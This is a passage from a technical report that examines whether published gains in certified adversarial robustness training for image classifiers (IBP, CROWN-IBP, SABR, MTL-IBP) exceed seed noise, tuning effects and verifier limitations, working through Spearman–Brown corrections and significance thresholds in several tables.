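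Le and Cao repeated Jordan's split with certified robustness. Across ten networks, they calculated the correlation between each network's score on its first 50 test images and its score on the other 50. The correlation was high on MNIST but sometimes weak on Mars Frost. They concluded that a seed that scores well on some test images cannot be relied on to score well on others.

A weak correlation between two halves of 50 images says little about a test set of 100, and less about one of 10,000, because small halves are so noisy. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this. Suppose that each half-score is a stable part, which is the same in both halves, plus independent luck. If the stable part has variance t and the luck in each half has variance v, the correlation between halves is r = t/(t + v). Averaging the halves leaves t unchanged but cuts the luck to v/2, so the stable share of the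 variance in the full score is

t/(t + v/2) = 2r/(1 + r).

For the lowest Mars Frost correlation, 0.311, this gives 0.622/1.311, or about 47%. The table applies the correction to every radius, and its last column shows the standard deviation that would remain with unlimited test images (own arithmetic).

| Dataset and radius | Correlation between halves | Stable share of the variance | Measured standard deviation (points) | Stable standard deviation (points) |
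|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.006 | 0.989 | 99% | 22.3 | 22.2 |
| MNIST, 0.007 | 0.986 | 99% | 28.9 | 28.8 |
| MNIST, 0.008 | 0.966 | 98% | 20.5 | 20.3 |
| Mars Frost, 0.0003 | 0.834 | 91% | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| Mars Frost, 0.0005 | 0.416 | 59% | 4.9 | 3.8 |
| Mars Frost, 0.0006 | 0.311 | 47% | 5.9 | 4.1 |
| Mars Frost, 0.0007 | 0.455 | 63% | 6.3 | 5.0 |
| Mars Frost, 0.0008 | 0.576 | 73% | 6.0 | 5.1 |
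| Mars Frost, 0.0009 | 0.733 | 85% | 11.8 | 10.9 |

Le and Cao doubt that more test data would much reduce the spread between seeds. They are right about MNIST, where the ten networks differ so much in how many digits the verifier can certify that the spread would be large on a test set of any size. They are only partly right about Mars Frost. At radius 0.0006, more images would reduce the standard deviation by almost a third. At 0.0009 the reduction would be small, but the standard deviation of 10.9 points would no longer be significantly larger, by Le and Cao's test, than the second-largest published gain, 8.5 points.

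Their two conclusions also conflict. If the differences between seeds are real, more test data can't remove them, and a network that does well on one large test set should do well on the next. If a good score doesn't carry over, the differences are due to chance, and more data would shrink them. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts that a correlation of r becomes kr/(1 + (k − 1)r) when the test is k times as long. With halves of 5,000 images, as in Jordan's experiment, the weakest Mars Frost correlation would rise from 0.31 to about 0.98. Le and Cao quote 0.03 for Jordan's networks at that size. So the Mars Frost networks differ far more consistently than Jordan's did, and 50 images were too few to show it.

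However, ten networks are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. The 95% interval around 0.311 runs from about −0.40 to 0.79, which allows a stable share anywhere from zero to 88%. For the lowest MNIST correlation, the stable share is at least 92% (own arithmetic). How the images are split also matters. Le and Cao cut the list of images in the middle, so if neighbouring files show similar terrain, the two halves may contain different kinds of terrain. Jordan put odd-numbered images in one half and even-numbered ones in the other, which is safer. Averaging over many random splits would be better and would need no further verification.

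### Time limits and the choice of verifier

A time limit can lower certified accuracy more for one method than for another, so the losses don't necessarily cancel when the methods are compared. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, after up to 1,000 seconds per image, Mao and colleagues' verifier had found neither a proof nor a successful attack for 11 images with the IBP network, 195 with SABR and 328 with MTL-IBP. If every image were decided, MTL-IBP's lead over SABR could be anywhere from −1.2 to 4.1 points (own arithmetic), compared with the 0.8 points they measured. The extremes are unlikely, since they require all of one method's undecided images to be robust and all of the other's to be attackable. Still, it is safer to claim that a network has higher certified accuracy under a stated time limit than that it is truly more robust.

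In practice, rankings seem to change little when the verifier's time limit is much shorter. Kaulen and colleagues compared methods by their Pareto fronts, the networks that no other network beats on both natural and certified accuracy. When they cut the limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 to 100 seconds, the fronts kept most of the same networks. At 2/255, total verification time fell from 1,311 to 208 hours for MTL-IBP and from 1,585 to 227 hours for SABR. They describe the reduction as more than tenfold, but these hours imply six- to sevenfold. On TinyImageNet, the limit had to be 250 seconds to get a similar result.

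Longer time limits still raised the certified accuracies, and Kaulen and colleagues recommend them for final results. A short limit is therefore fine for comparing methods within one study, but not for comparing a new score with a published one that had a longer limit. Mao and colleagues complain that papers often compare new scores with quoted ones even though the verifier and time budget differ. The effect of a time limit also depends on the hardware, since a faster graphics card can finish more proofs in the same time.

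Two strong verifiers with enough time give almost the same score. Mao and colleagues compared their verifier, MN-BaB, with OVAL on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. At 2/255, both verifiers certified 6,436 images, and another 15 were certified by only one or the other. At 8/255, they differed on nine images. Switching verifiers could therefore change certified accuracy by at most 0.15 points at 2/255 and 0.09 at 8/255, well below the seed noise. Mao and colleagues point out that both verifiers use the same principles, so they could still share a weakness that this comparison wouldn't reveal.

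### Rounding errors

Timeouts make a network look less robust than it is, but rounding errors can produce a false proof of robustness. Many verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, although computers store numbers with limited digits. If the correct class wins by a margin close to zero, rounding can change the answer. Le and Cao report that in the 2025 verifier competition, running the same verification on different hardware sometimes gave different results for this reason.

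False proofs are hard to catch because nobody knows the right answer for most problems. Under the rules in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, a verifier earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one. When two verifiers disagree, the one that reports a counterexample has to produce it. A false proof is therefore penalized only if another verifier finds a valid counterexample.

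Whether a counterexample is valid can depend on rounding. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance. As a result, one verifier could prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the input had to obey the limits exactly. A counterexample whose output met the conditions only within a tolerance of 0.0001 still earned full points but could not count against another verifier's proof. The organisers also standardised the software that runs the network, though they concede that borderline cases may give different results elsewhere.

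None of this work directly measures how rounding errors affect certified accuracy. The 15 disagreements between MN-BaB and OVAL suggest that the effect is small, because any rounding error that changed only one verifier's result would be among them. Rounding is a minor worry for a gain of half a point on CIFAR-10, but it is worth rerunning the verifier at higher numerical precision to check a gain of five images on MNIST.

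### The confidence level in randomized smoothing

Papers on randomized smoothing state a confidence level, often 99.9%. This level covers only the error from randomly sampling noisy copies of one image, with the trained network held fixed, so it does not include seed noise.

In an invented example, 9,000 of 10,000 noisy copies receive the same answer. The true share over all possible noise could be slightly below 90%, so the method uses a lower limit that holds with 99.9% confidence, here about 89.1%. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation s, the certified L2 radius is s × Φ⁻¹(0.891), where Φ⁻¹(0.891) is the point on a standard bell curve with 89.1% of the area below it. With s = 0.5, the radius is about 0.62, compared with 0.64 if the share were exactly 90% (own arithmetic). More noisy copies would narrow this gap.

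The 99.9% confidence level means that the procedure issues a false certificate for a given image at most once in a thousand repetitions of the vote, on average. Over 10,000 test images, that allows an average of up to ten false certificates, or 0.1 points of certified accuracy. It does not mean that 99.9% of retrained networks would be certified on that image, and it does not account for the choice of test images. Smoothing studies commonly use 500 test images, which gives a score near 50% a standard error of 2.2 points, however many noisy copies of each image are used.

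## Picking seeds and tuning settings

The tests so far assume that a published score comes from an ordinary run. Often it is the best of several, because researchers kept the luckiest seed or tuned the new method more carefully than the baseline. A seed test doesn't correct for either practice. If the baseline is poorly tuned, retraining both methods with new seeds will keep reproducing the gain.

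### The best of several seeds

If a method's scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best of three runs is on average about 0.85σ above the method's mean. The table converts this into percentage points using the pooled noise figures from CTBENCH (this report's calculation).

| Runs | Average lead of the best run over the mean | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MNIST, 0.3 |
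|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85σ | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 1.16σ | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.18 |

According to Mao and colleagues, the published results they compare against are each the best of three seeds. This can make a faithful reproduction look like a failure. Their own three runs of MTL-IBP at 8/255 average 35.23%, 0.21 points below the published 35.44%, but picking the best of three would raise a score by about 0.30 points.

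When both methods get three runs, both scores are too high by about the same amount and the average gain is right. The comparison becomes unfair when one method gets more runs. Suppose two methods are identical, but the new one gets k runs and the baseline gets m. The best run is equally likely to be any of the k + m, so the new method wins with probability k/(k + m). With ten runs against one, it wins ten times out of eleven. Its gain would also exceed the single-run threshold of 2.8σ in about 14% of such comparisons, instead of the intended 2.5% (own arithmetic).

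This can happen without anyone deliberately picking a seed. Mao and colleagues used one fixed seed for every experiment, so they chose each method's settings by how well they worked with that seed. They later trained each method with three seeds. In 23 of the 30 combinations of method and setting, the score in their main comparison is higher than the three-seed mean. An ordinary seed would score above the mean about half the time, and would do so in 23 or more combinations only about once in 400 tries. On average, the scores in the main comparison exceed the three-seed means by about half a standard deviation across seeds (own arithmetic).

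The main run is probably one of the three, in which case it leads the other two by about 0.77σ, almost as much as picking the best of three would give. None of the 30 scores lies more than 1.15 reported standard deviations from its mean, which is the furthest one of three runs can lie if the standard deviation comes from dividing the sum of squared deviations by two. If Mao and colleagues had divided by three, about twelve of the scores should have exceeded that limit, so their noise figures probably don't need the 22% correction mentioned earlier (own arithmetic).

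One of their tuning experiments shows how seed noise can affect which setting researchers choose. They trained IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 with different strengths of L1 regularisation, a penalty on large weights. The network certified 55.45% of the images with no penalty and 55.99% with the smallest penalty, so they kept the smallest penalty. Over three seeds, that setting averaged 55.32%, slightly below the single run without any penalty. The apparent benefit of 0.54 points may be entirely due to the seed.

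Changing a setting therefore gives the method another random draw, even if the seed stays the same. For the MNIST results in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović and colleagues trained with several radii for each test radius and reported the best result. If four radii were equally good, the best of the four runs would on average lie about 1.03σ above the mean (own arithmetic). They reused the MNIST settings for FashionMNIST without further tuning, so those scores are not inflated this way, although the settings may suit some methods better than others.

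Choosing which experiment to quote has the same effect. Le and Cao took the largest gain that each of the eleven papers reported in any experiment. If a paper compares two equally good methods in five settings, with one run of each, the largest of the five differences will favour the new method by about 1.6σ on average (own arithmetic).

### Choosing a network to deploy

Le and Cao object to picking the best seed because it tunes the seed on data that should have been kept for the final check. They add that a large improvement from the seed alone gives little confidence that the network has learned the structure of the problem. But they also give a defence of the practice for people who need a single network. Verification concerns one specific network, so one might as well train ten and keep the one with the most certificates.

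The first objection is right about the score, though the certificates themselves stay valid. What becomes unreliable is the estimate of how many new images the verifier could certify, because the winning network probably owes part of its lead to luck with the test images. On average, the part of the lead that carries over to new images is

(measured lead) × (stable share of the variance).

On Mars Frost at radius 0.0006, the best of ten networks would lead the average by about 9.1 points. The stable share there was about 47%, so about 4.3 points of that lead should remain on new images. On MNIST, nearly all of the lead would remain (own arithmetic).

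Developers can remedy this by choosing the network on one set of images and measuring its certified accuracy on another. The second score is an unbiased estimate for the chosen network, however many seeds they tried. If they have time, they can also run the verifier on each new input instead of relying on an estimate.

Le and Cao's second objection is weaker. A sound verifier checks every allowed perturbation, whether or not the network has learned anything sensible. It is reasonable to worry about unverified inputs, but that worry applies equally to a network trained from the first seed someone tried.

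Choosing the best network on separate data still doesn't show that the training method is better, because the baseline might have improved just as much with ten tries. "Train ten networks and keep the best" could count as a method in its own right, but a fair test would have to give the baseline the same ten runs and the same selection images. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, keeping the best of ten would give a lead of about 0.65 points over an average run, of which at least 0.37 should carry over to new images (own arithmetic). Anyone who needs the best possible network may find this worth ten times the computing time.

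### Baselines with poor settings

Authors usually know their own method best and have the strongest reason to tune it. They often copy the baseline's score from an older paper, whose authors may have tried fewer settings or used worse code. Mao and colleagues accuse earlier work of systematically under-tuning baselines to show an advantage over them.

To make the comparison fairer, they put six certified training methods into one code base and tuned each of them. They searched over the L1 penalty strength, the robust loss weight, sometimes the training radius, and each method's own settings. They also corrected errors in batch normalisation, which rescales values inside a network using the averages of the current batch of images. Some earlier programs changed those averages more than once before updating the weights.

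The table compares IBP, the oldest of the six methods, with the best of the other five before and after this work. I calculated the leads myself.

| Setting | IBP, published | IBP, re-tuned | Best newer method, published | Best newer method, re-tuned | Lead, published | Lead, re-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 97.95 | 98.26 | 98.39 | 98.52 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.10 | 93.80 | 93.62 | 93.95 | 0.52 | 0.15 |
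| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 52.85 | 55.99 | 63.24 | 64.41 | 10.39 | 8.42 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 34.97 | 35.28 | 35.44 | 35.41 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 17.87 | 19.82 | 26.09 | 27.73 | 8.22 | 7.91 |

At the large radii, MNIST 0.3 and CIFAR-10 8/255, the newer methods' lead over IBP falls by more than two thirds, and seed noise could explain what remains. In the three-seed means, the best newer method is ahead of IBP by 0.08 points on MNIST and 0.33 on CIFAR-10, but the leads would need to be about 0.21 and 0.62 points to be significant (own arithmetic). At the small radii, the newer methods keep most of their advantage. They are still about eight points ahead on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet.

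IBP's improvement on MNIST at 0.3 is far too large to be seed noise. Its three-seed mean is 93.82%, which is 0.72 points, or about six seed standard deviations, above the published score. The published score was the best of three runs, so the true improvement is probably slightly larger. With the published settings, the new code gave 93.18%, so most of the improvement appeared only after tuning.

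Mao and colleagues warn that one can't fully separate the effects of code and tuning, because their corrections made it possible to use settings that didn't work before. In another experiment, they trained a five-layer network with their own code and with the older code released for MTL-IBP, using settings tuned for their seven-layer network. IBP certified 92.88% of the images with their code and only 81.81% with the older code. For MTL-IBP, the figures were 92.49% and 91.45%. A researcher using the older code would have credited MTL-IBP with a gain of almost ten points, while one using the newer code would have found IBP slightly ahead. One method can therefore suffer much more than another from settings that don't suit the code. The experiment doesn't show that the older code is always worse, because the settings were tuned with the newer code.

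### When natural accuracy changes too

Most certified training methods have a setting that trades natural accuracy against certified accuracy. In MTL-IBP, this setting is the weight of the IBP loss. Up to a point, a larger weight makes the network easier to certify but worse at classifying unperturbed images. A researcher can therefore raise certified accuracy by changing this setting, without improving the method.

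On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the original MTL-IBP paper reported 80.11% natural and 63.24% certified accuracy. Mao and colleagues obtained 78.82% and 64.41%, a loss of 1.29 points in natural accuracy and a gain of 1.17 in certified accuracy. The difference partly reflects different tuning goals. Mao and colleagues tuned for certified accuracy and treated natural accuracy as a bonus, whereas the original paper tuned for the sum of the two, according to Kaulen and colleagues. By that sum, the networks are almost equal, at 143.4 for the original and 143.2 for Mao and colleagues (own arithmetic).

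Giving up natural accuracy can raise certified accuracy by as much as the gains that researchers attribute to new methods. Of two MTL-IBP networks that Kaulen and colleagues trained at 8/255, one has 55.29% natural and 34.49% certified accuracy, and the other has 54.18% natural and 35.27% certified accuracy. The second network's natural accuracy is 1.11 points lower, and its certified accuracy is 0.78 points higher. Seed noise could account for some of that 0.78-point gain, but the gain is larger than MTL-IBP's published lead of 0.47 points over IBP.

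### Comparing methods across the whole trade-off

Kaulen and colleagues compare whole Pareto fronts of natural and certified accuracy to avoid depending on one arbitrary point. They searched for a front for each of IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP, using the same seven-layer architecture and budget for each method.

1. A search program trained a network with ten random settings to begin with. It then fitted a statistical model that predicts both accuracies for untried settings and chose each new trial to extend the front as much as possible. Settings with very low natural or certified accuracy did not count.
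2. Kaulen and colleagues ran three such searches with different seeds, each with 100 trials, and merged the results. This gave 300 trials for a method on each benchmark.
3. During the search, they used only fast verification methods. They then ran α,β-CROWN, with up to 1,000 seconds per image in the main experiments, on the networks that made the front. If the front had more than five networks, they grouped those with nearly equal scores and verified one from each group.

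Besides the usual trade-off settings, the search covered the optimiser, the learning rate, the length of each training phase, the training radius and the strength of the simulated attacks. It also included a gradual shift from the ordinary loss to the certified loss, which later work on IBP and CROWN-IBP had dropped. This shift was among the most important settings for both methods.

At small radii, the newer methods are clearly better. Only SABR and MTL-IBP networks made the combined front on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet. SABR did best when natural accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP reached the highest certified accuracies. But MTL-IBP's lead over CROWN-IBP at 2/255 shrank by about half, from 7.30 points in CTBENCH to 3.60 points in Kaulen and colleagues' results (own arithmetic). Their best certified accuracies were 64.54% for MTL-IBP and 60.94% for CROWN-IBP. Some of the decrease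 may be due to the version of CROWN-IBP. Mao and colleagues used a shortcut that saves computation, and Kaulen and colleagues left it out on CIFAR-10 because results were generally better without it.

At 8/255, all four methods contributed to the combined front and the differences were modest. IBP reached 35.35% certified accuracy, compared with 35.27% for MTL-IBP. MTL-IBP led by 3.2 points in natural accuracy, compared with 5.8 points in CTBENCH. On MNIST at 0.3, IBP had the highest certified accuracy that Kaulen and colleagues list, 94.00%, ahead of MTL-IBP at 93.73%. This difference is smaller than the threshold for seed noise, and the verifier had only 300 seconds per image on MNIST, which may have slightly lowered MTL-IBP's certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that methods have probably reached a limit on this benchmark, and that progress at large radii has stalled.

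Their search scores settings with fast verification methods, which may rank them in the wrong order. This matters most for MTL-IBP, because the fast methods certify far fewer of its images than a full verifier does. Among the ten MTL-IBP networks that they fully verified at 2/255, the rank correlation between the fast and full scores was only 0.33. At 8/255 it was 0.98. The search may therefore have missed better MTL-IBP settings at the smaller radius. However, ten networks already selected for good scores are a poor sample for estimating this correlation, and they can't show how well the fast scores exclude bad settings.

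Seed noise also affects the fronts, because the search trained each setting only once. Kaulen and colleagues acknowledge that lucky networks can displace unlucky ones. When they retrained the chosen settings with three seeds, some did worse than others on both accuracies and no longer belonged on the front. They therefore count only differences above 0.5 points, the largest standard deviation they saw among the retrained networks. That threshold is too low for comparing single runs, because with the pooled CTBENCH noise at 2/255, two equally good methods would differ by more than 0.5 points about 40% of the time (own arithmetic). This makes their small differences uncertain. Their results at large radii still show, without precise rankings, that the claimed advantages over IBP are hard to find once IBP and the other methods all have good settings.

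### Tuning on the test images

Kaulen and colleagues say that researchers in this field commonly tune settings on the test set. They call the practice clearly problematic, but followed it in their main comparison so that their results would be comparable with earlier ones. To see how much it matters, they repeated the tuning on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the training images set aside for that purpose, and used the test images only for the final scores.

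The networks tuned on the test set always beat those tuned on separate images at 2/255, and almost always did at 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated how well certified training works on new images.

The direction of this result is convincing, but part of the gap may come from training on fewer images, since a fifth of the training set was set aside. Kaulen and colleagues don't mention retraining with the chosen settings on the full training set, which would show how much of the gap comes from tuning on the test images.

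A rough calculation suggests that luck with the test images adds only a few tenths of a point. If ten settings are equally good at 2/255, the best of the ten will score about 0.65 points too high on average. At most 0.28 points of this comes from luck with the images, and the rest comes from real differences between the trained networks, which retraining with new seeds would remove (own arithmetic). A much larger gap between the two fronts would suggest that the smaller training set is the cause.

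Much of this inflation cancels out of the gain between two methods if both had the same number of trials on the same images, but not if someone tunes the new method on the test set and takes the baseline's settings from an older paper.

### Tuning effects compared with seed noise

The table shows how much certified accuracy changed when someone else tuned a method. The first two rows compare published scores with those in CTBENCH, and the other rows compare CTBENCH with the best certified accuracy that Kaulen and colleagues list. The last column, which I calculated, divides the change by the pooled seed standard deviation.

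| Method and setting | Before | After | Change (points) | Change in seed standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, MNIST 0.3 | 93.10 | 93.80 | 0.70 | 6 |
| IBP, CIFAR-10 2/255 | 52.85 | 55.99 | 3.14 | 7 |
| IBP, CIFAR-10 8/255 | 35.28 | 35.35 | 0.07 | 0.2 |
| CROWN-IBP, CIFAR-10 2/255 | 57.11 | 60.94 | 3.83 | 9 |
| SABR, CIFAR-10 2/255 | 63.61 | 64.44 | 0.83 | 2 |
| MTL-IBP, CIFAR-10 2/255 | 64.41 | 64.54 | 0.13 | 0.3 |
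| SABR, TinyImageNet 1/255 | 20.96 | 28.86 | 7.90 | 30 |
| MTL-IBP, TinyImageNet 1/255 | 27.73 | 30.67 | 2.94 | 11 |

A difference between single runs needs to be about three seed standard deviations to be significant, and five of the eight changes are well above that. Better settings can therefore matter much more than the seed. But IBP at 8/255 and MTL-IBP at 2/255 hardly improved, presumably because earlier researchers had already found good settings for certified accuracy.

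Differences in code could also contribute. Kaulen and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10 by training with published settings in their own library. IBP scored 0.36 points higher than published at 2/255, while MTL-IBP scored 1.26 points lower at 2/255 and 2.31 lower at 8/255, so their code doesn't seem to favour the newer method. They did not run this check on TinyImageNet, where the largest improvements occurred.

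The TinyImageNet results are the clearest evidence that seed tests alone are not enough. In CTBENCH's main comparison, MTL-IBP led SABR by 6.77 points, a difference that easily passed the seed test. After Kaulen and colleagues searched for better settings, the lead was 1.81 points, and the SABR network had slightly higher natural accuracy. The significance test correctly showed that the two methods differed under the settings Mao and colleagues had chosen. But running more seeds with those settings could not have revealed that better settings would remove almost three quarters of the difference.

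Part of the reason may be that Mao and colleagues mostly kept the published value or tried larger ones when they tuned the size of SABR's small box around the attack point. On TinyImageNet they ended with a box 0.4 times the full radius. Kaulen and colleagues searched values as low as 0.001 and found this setting highly important on every benchmark. Mao and colleagues also observed that the best networks for small radii need less of the constraint that large boxes impose.

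The number of trials matters less than whether they cover the right settings. At 2/255, the ranges that Mao and colleagues list allow 84 combinations for IBP and 252 for MTL-IBP. Even if they tried every combination and all were equally good, the extra trials would give MTL-IBP an unfair advantage of only about 0.16 points (own arithmetic). On TinyImageNet, missing the right range for SABR's box and other settings may have lowered its result by several points.

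A thorough search takes a lot of computing time, though in some settings less than full verification. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues needed about 237 hours for the 300 trials, less than a fifth of the time they needed to verify the front. Fifty trials per search usually gave a good approximation, but important improvements sometimes appeared only after 75. They advise anyone short of computing time to shorten the verifier's time limit before cutting the number of trials.

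## Published gains put to the test

The published gains of the six IBP-based methods are the easiest to judge because CTBENCH gives a seed noise figure for each method. Mao and colleagues quote the published scores from earlier papers, and these quotations look reliable where a second source exists. The CROWN-IBP scores for MNIST at both radii and for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 exactly match those in Zhang and colleagues' own paper.

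Each published score is the best of three seeds, which lowers the threshold for a significant gain. The best of three runs has a standard deviation of about 0.75σ, rather than σ for a single run, so the difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of 1.06σ instead of 1.41σ. A gain therefore needs to exceed about 2.3σ to be significant at the 5% level, compared with 3.1σ for single runs (own arithmetic, allowing for the uncertainty in σ).

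### Five claims about IBP-based training

The table applies both thresholds to five published gains in certified accuracy. All figures are in percentage points. The gains and thresholds are this report's own calculations, and the re-tuned gains are differences between the three-seed means in CTBENCH.

| Claim | Published gain | Seed noise (σ) | Threshold, single runs | Threshold, best of three | Re-tuned gain | Verdict |
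|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP to SABR, CIFAR-10 2/255 | 9.99 | 0.42 | 1.30 | 0.97 | 8.30 | Real and large |
| SABR to MTL-IBP, CIFAR-10 2/255 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 1.30 | 0.97 | 0.38 | Within seed noise |
| IBP to MTL-IBP, CIFAR-10 8/255 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 1.09 | 0.82 | 0.24 | Within seed noise |
| SABR to MTL-IBP, TinyImageNet 1/255 | 5.63 | 0.26 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 6.35 | Above seed noise, but the size depends on tuning |
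| IBP to TAPS, MNIST 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.08 | Above seed noise, but gone after re-tuning |

SABR's gain in certified robustness over IBP at 2/255 is well beyond seed noise, which would have to be about ten times the measured figure to explain it. SABR also raised natural accuracy from 66.84% to 79.24%, so the gain did not require giving up natural accuracy.

MTL-IBP's gain of 0.40 points over SABR is less than half of the lower threshold. The re-tuned means differ by nearly the same amount, which is mildly encouraging, but the interval around that difference still includes zero. Detecting a true gain of 0.40 points with 80% probability would take about 18 runs of each method, or roughly 100 days on one graphics card (own arithmetic).

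At 8/255, MTL-IBP's gain over IBP in certified accuracy is also too small to separate from noise, but its gain in natural accuracy is large enough. In the published results, natural accuracy rose 4.41 points, from 48.94% to 53.35%, and the re-tuned means differ by 4.98 points. Seed noise in natural accuracy is about 0.31 points in this setting, so a difference of about one point between single runs is enough to separate a gain from noise (own arithmetic). The evidence therefore supports the claim that MTL-IBP classifies more unperturbed images correctly than IBP while certifying about as many.

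On TinyImageNet, the gain of 5.63 points is seven times the single-run threshold, too large to be seed noise. Poor settings for SABR can explain most of it, since the lead was only 1.81 points in Kaulen and colleagues' wider search. That smaller lead still exceeds the threshold, though both scores are the best of many trials.

The MNIST gain exceeds the estimated seed noise, but TAPS was compared with a weak version of IBP. A best-of-three gain of 0.52 points would be insignificant only if seed noise were at least about 0.23 points, and the upper end of the CTBENCH interval is 0.20. The published TAPS networks were therefore probably better than the published IBP networks. But after Mao and colleagues tuned both methods, IBP averaged 93.82% and TAPS 93.90%. The 95% interval for this difference runs from about −0.13 to 0.29 points, which excludes the published gain (own arithmetic).

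### Each new method against the best one before it

A new method can beat IBP without improving on the best earlier method, so the next table compares each new method with the best earlier score among the six methods in CTBENCH. TAPS and STAPS come from the same paper, so the table uses whichever scored higher. Each cell gives the gain in the published scores, then the gain in the re-tuned means. Bold marks gains above the corresponding threshold (own arithmetic, in points).

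| Setting | SABR | TAPS or STAPS | MTL-IBP | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | **0.27**; **0.17** | **0.17**; 0.08 | −0.01; −0.19 | 0.13; 0.10 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | **0.30**; −0.20 | 0.22; 0.06 | 0.00; −0.08 | 0.28; 0.21 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | **8.87**; **6.93** | 0.14; 0.34 | 0.26; 0.04 | 0.97; 0.75 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.16; −0.02 | −0.03; 0.33 | 0.31; −0.09 | 0.82; 0.63 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | **2.53**; −0.55 | **1.70**; 0.34 | **3.93**; **5.46** | 0.60; 0.46 |

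Seven of the fifteen published steps exceed the threshold, but only three of the re-tuned ones do. Two of the three are large gains, by SABR on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and by MTL-IBP on TinyImageNet. The third is a gain of 0.17 points by SABR on MNIST at 0.1. At the two large radii, MNIST 0.3 and CIFAR-10 8/255, no re-tuned step exceeds the threshold.

This comparison is slightly unfair to new methods, because the best of several earlier scores is likely to be a lucky one and so harder to beat than a typical score. SABR's negative result on TinyImageNet also deserves little weight, because Kaulen and colleagues later raised its certified accuracy there by almost eight points with better settings.

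STAPS gained about a third of a point in three of the re-tuned settings. These gains may be real, but three seeds are too few to confirm a gain of that size on CIFAR-10 or TinyImageNet.

### The largest gain in Le and Cao's survey

Le and Cao's table lists the largest gain in each paper but omits the dataset, the radius and the baseline. A reader has to find all three before choosing a noise figure.

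The largest listed gain, 9.85 points, comes from Zhang and colleagues' CROWN-IBP paper. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, they report a verified error of 46.03%, compared with the 55.88% they quote for IBP from Gowal and colleagues.

Nobody has published the seed noise of the large network that Zhang and colleagues used, but it would have to be about 3.6 points to make a single-run gain of this size insignificant. That is more than five times the largest CTBENCH figure in this setting (own arithmetic). Zhang and colleagues also trained eight medium-sized designs with each method. In the runs without an ordinary loss term, the errors ranged from 55.47 to 58.54% for IBP and from 49.57 to 52.59% for CROWN-IBP. Even the worst CROWN-IBP network beat the best IBP network, so CROWN-IBP had the lower error on all eight designs. If the methods were equally good, the chance of either one winning all eight would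 be 1 in 128 (own arithmetic).

CROWN-IBP was therefore better than the IBP training of 2019, but the size of the gain is doubtful. Zhang and colleagues certified their own network with CROWN-IBP's linear bounds but took the baseline's error from plain intervals. They note that Gowal and colleagues had also published a lower error from a slower, stronger verifier. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) lists IBP at 50.0% certified accuracy for the same dataset and radius. The natural accuracy it reports matches the baseline's, so this is almost certainly the same network certified with the stronger verifier.

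CROWN-IBP's certified accuracy of 53.97% is a gain of only about 4 points over 50.0%. This comparison understates the gain, because a stronger verifier would probably have certified more images on CROWN-IBP's network too. In CTBENCH, switching from the linear bounds to the full verifier added 2.25 points for a CROWN-IBP network. If the 2019 network had improved as much, the gain would have been about 6 points (own arithmetic). The choice of verifier could therefore account for several points of the largest gain in the survey.

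Better IBP training then removed most of CROWN-IBP's remaining lead over IBP. In CTBENCH, where both methods use modern training and the same verifier, CROWN-IBP leads by 1.37 points.

At 8/255, the result reversed. Zhang and colleagues reported a verified error of 66.94%, but the gain depends heavily on the choice of IBP baseline:

| IBP baseline at 8/255 | Verified error (%) | CROWN-IBP's gain (points) |
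|---|---|---|
| Published by Gowal and colleagues | 68.44 | 1.50 |
| Best of Zhang and colleagues' own IBP runs with the same large network | 70.81 | 3.87 |
| Gowal and colleagues' result without an extra attack loss | 73.52 | 6.58 |

Zhang and colleagues argue for the last baseline because they learned from Gowal and colleagues that the published figure required an additional loss on attacked images. All three gains exceed the single-run threshold of 1.09 points. In CTBENCH, however, IBP averages 34.99% certified accuracy and CROWN-IBP 32.49%, a lead for IBP of 2.50 points, or about four times the threshold for three-seed means (own arithmetic). Part of this lead may come from the shortcut in CTBENCH's version of CROWN-IBP. Kaulen and colleagues found that this shortcut usually lowers results on CIFAR-10.

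### Does CROWN-IBP report its noise?

Le and Cao are technically right to mark the CROWN-IBP paper as giving no confidence interval, but they are wrong to write that none of the eleven papers reports any estimate of uncertainty. An appendix to the CROWN-IBP paper gives standard deviations over five runs for ten small MNIST networks at four radii. These are the figures used earlier to compare architectures, and Zhang and colleagues present them as evidence that their training is stable and reproducible.

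One of the ten designs has a verified error of 10.6% at radius 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.06 points. Multiplying that standard deviation by 2.78 and dividing by √5 gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.07 points for the mean (own calculation).

The appendix still does not test the paper's main claim. All the repeated networks use CROWN-IBP, so they provide no noise figure for the IBP baseline. None was trained on CIFAR-10, where the listed gain occurred.

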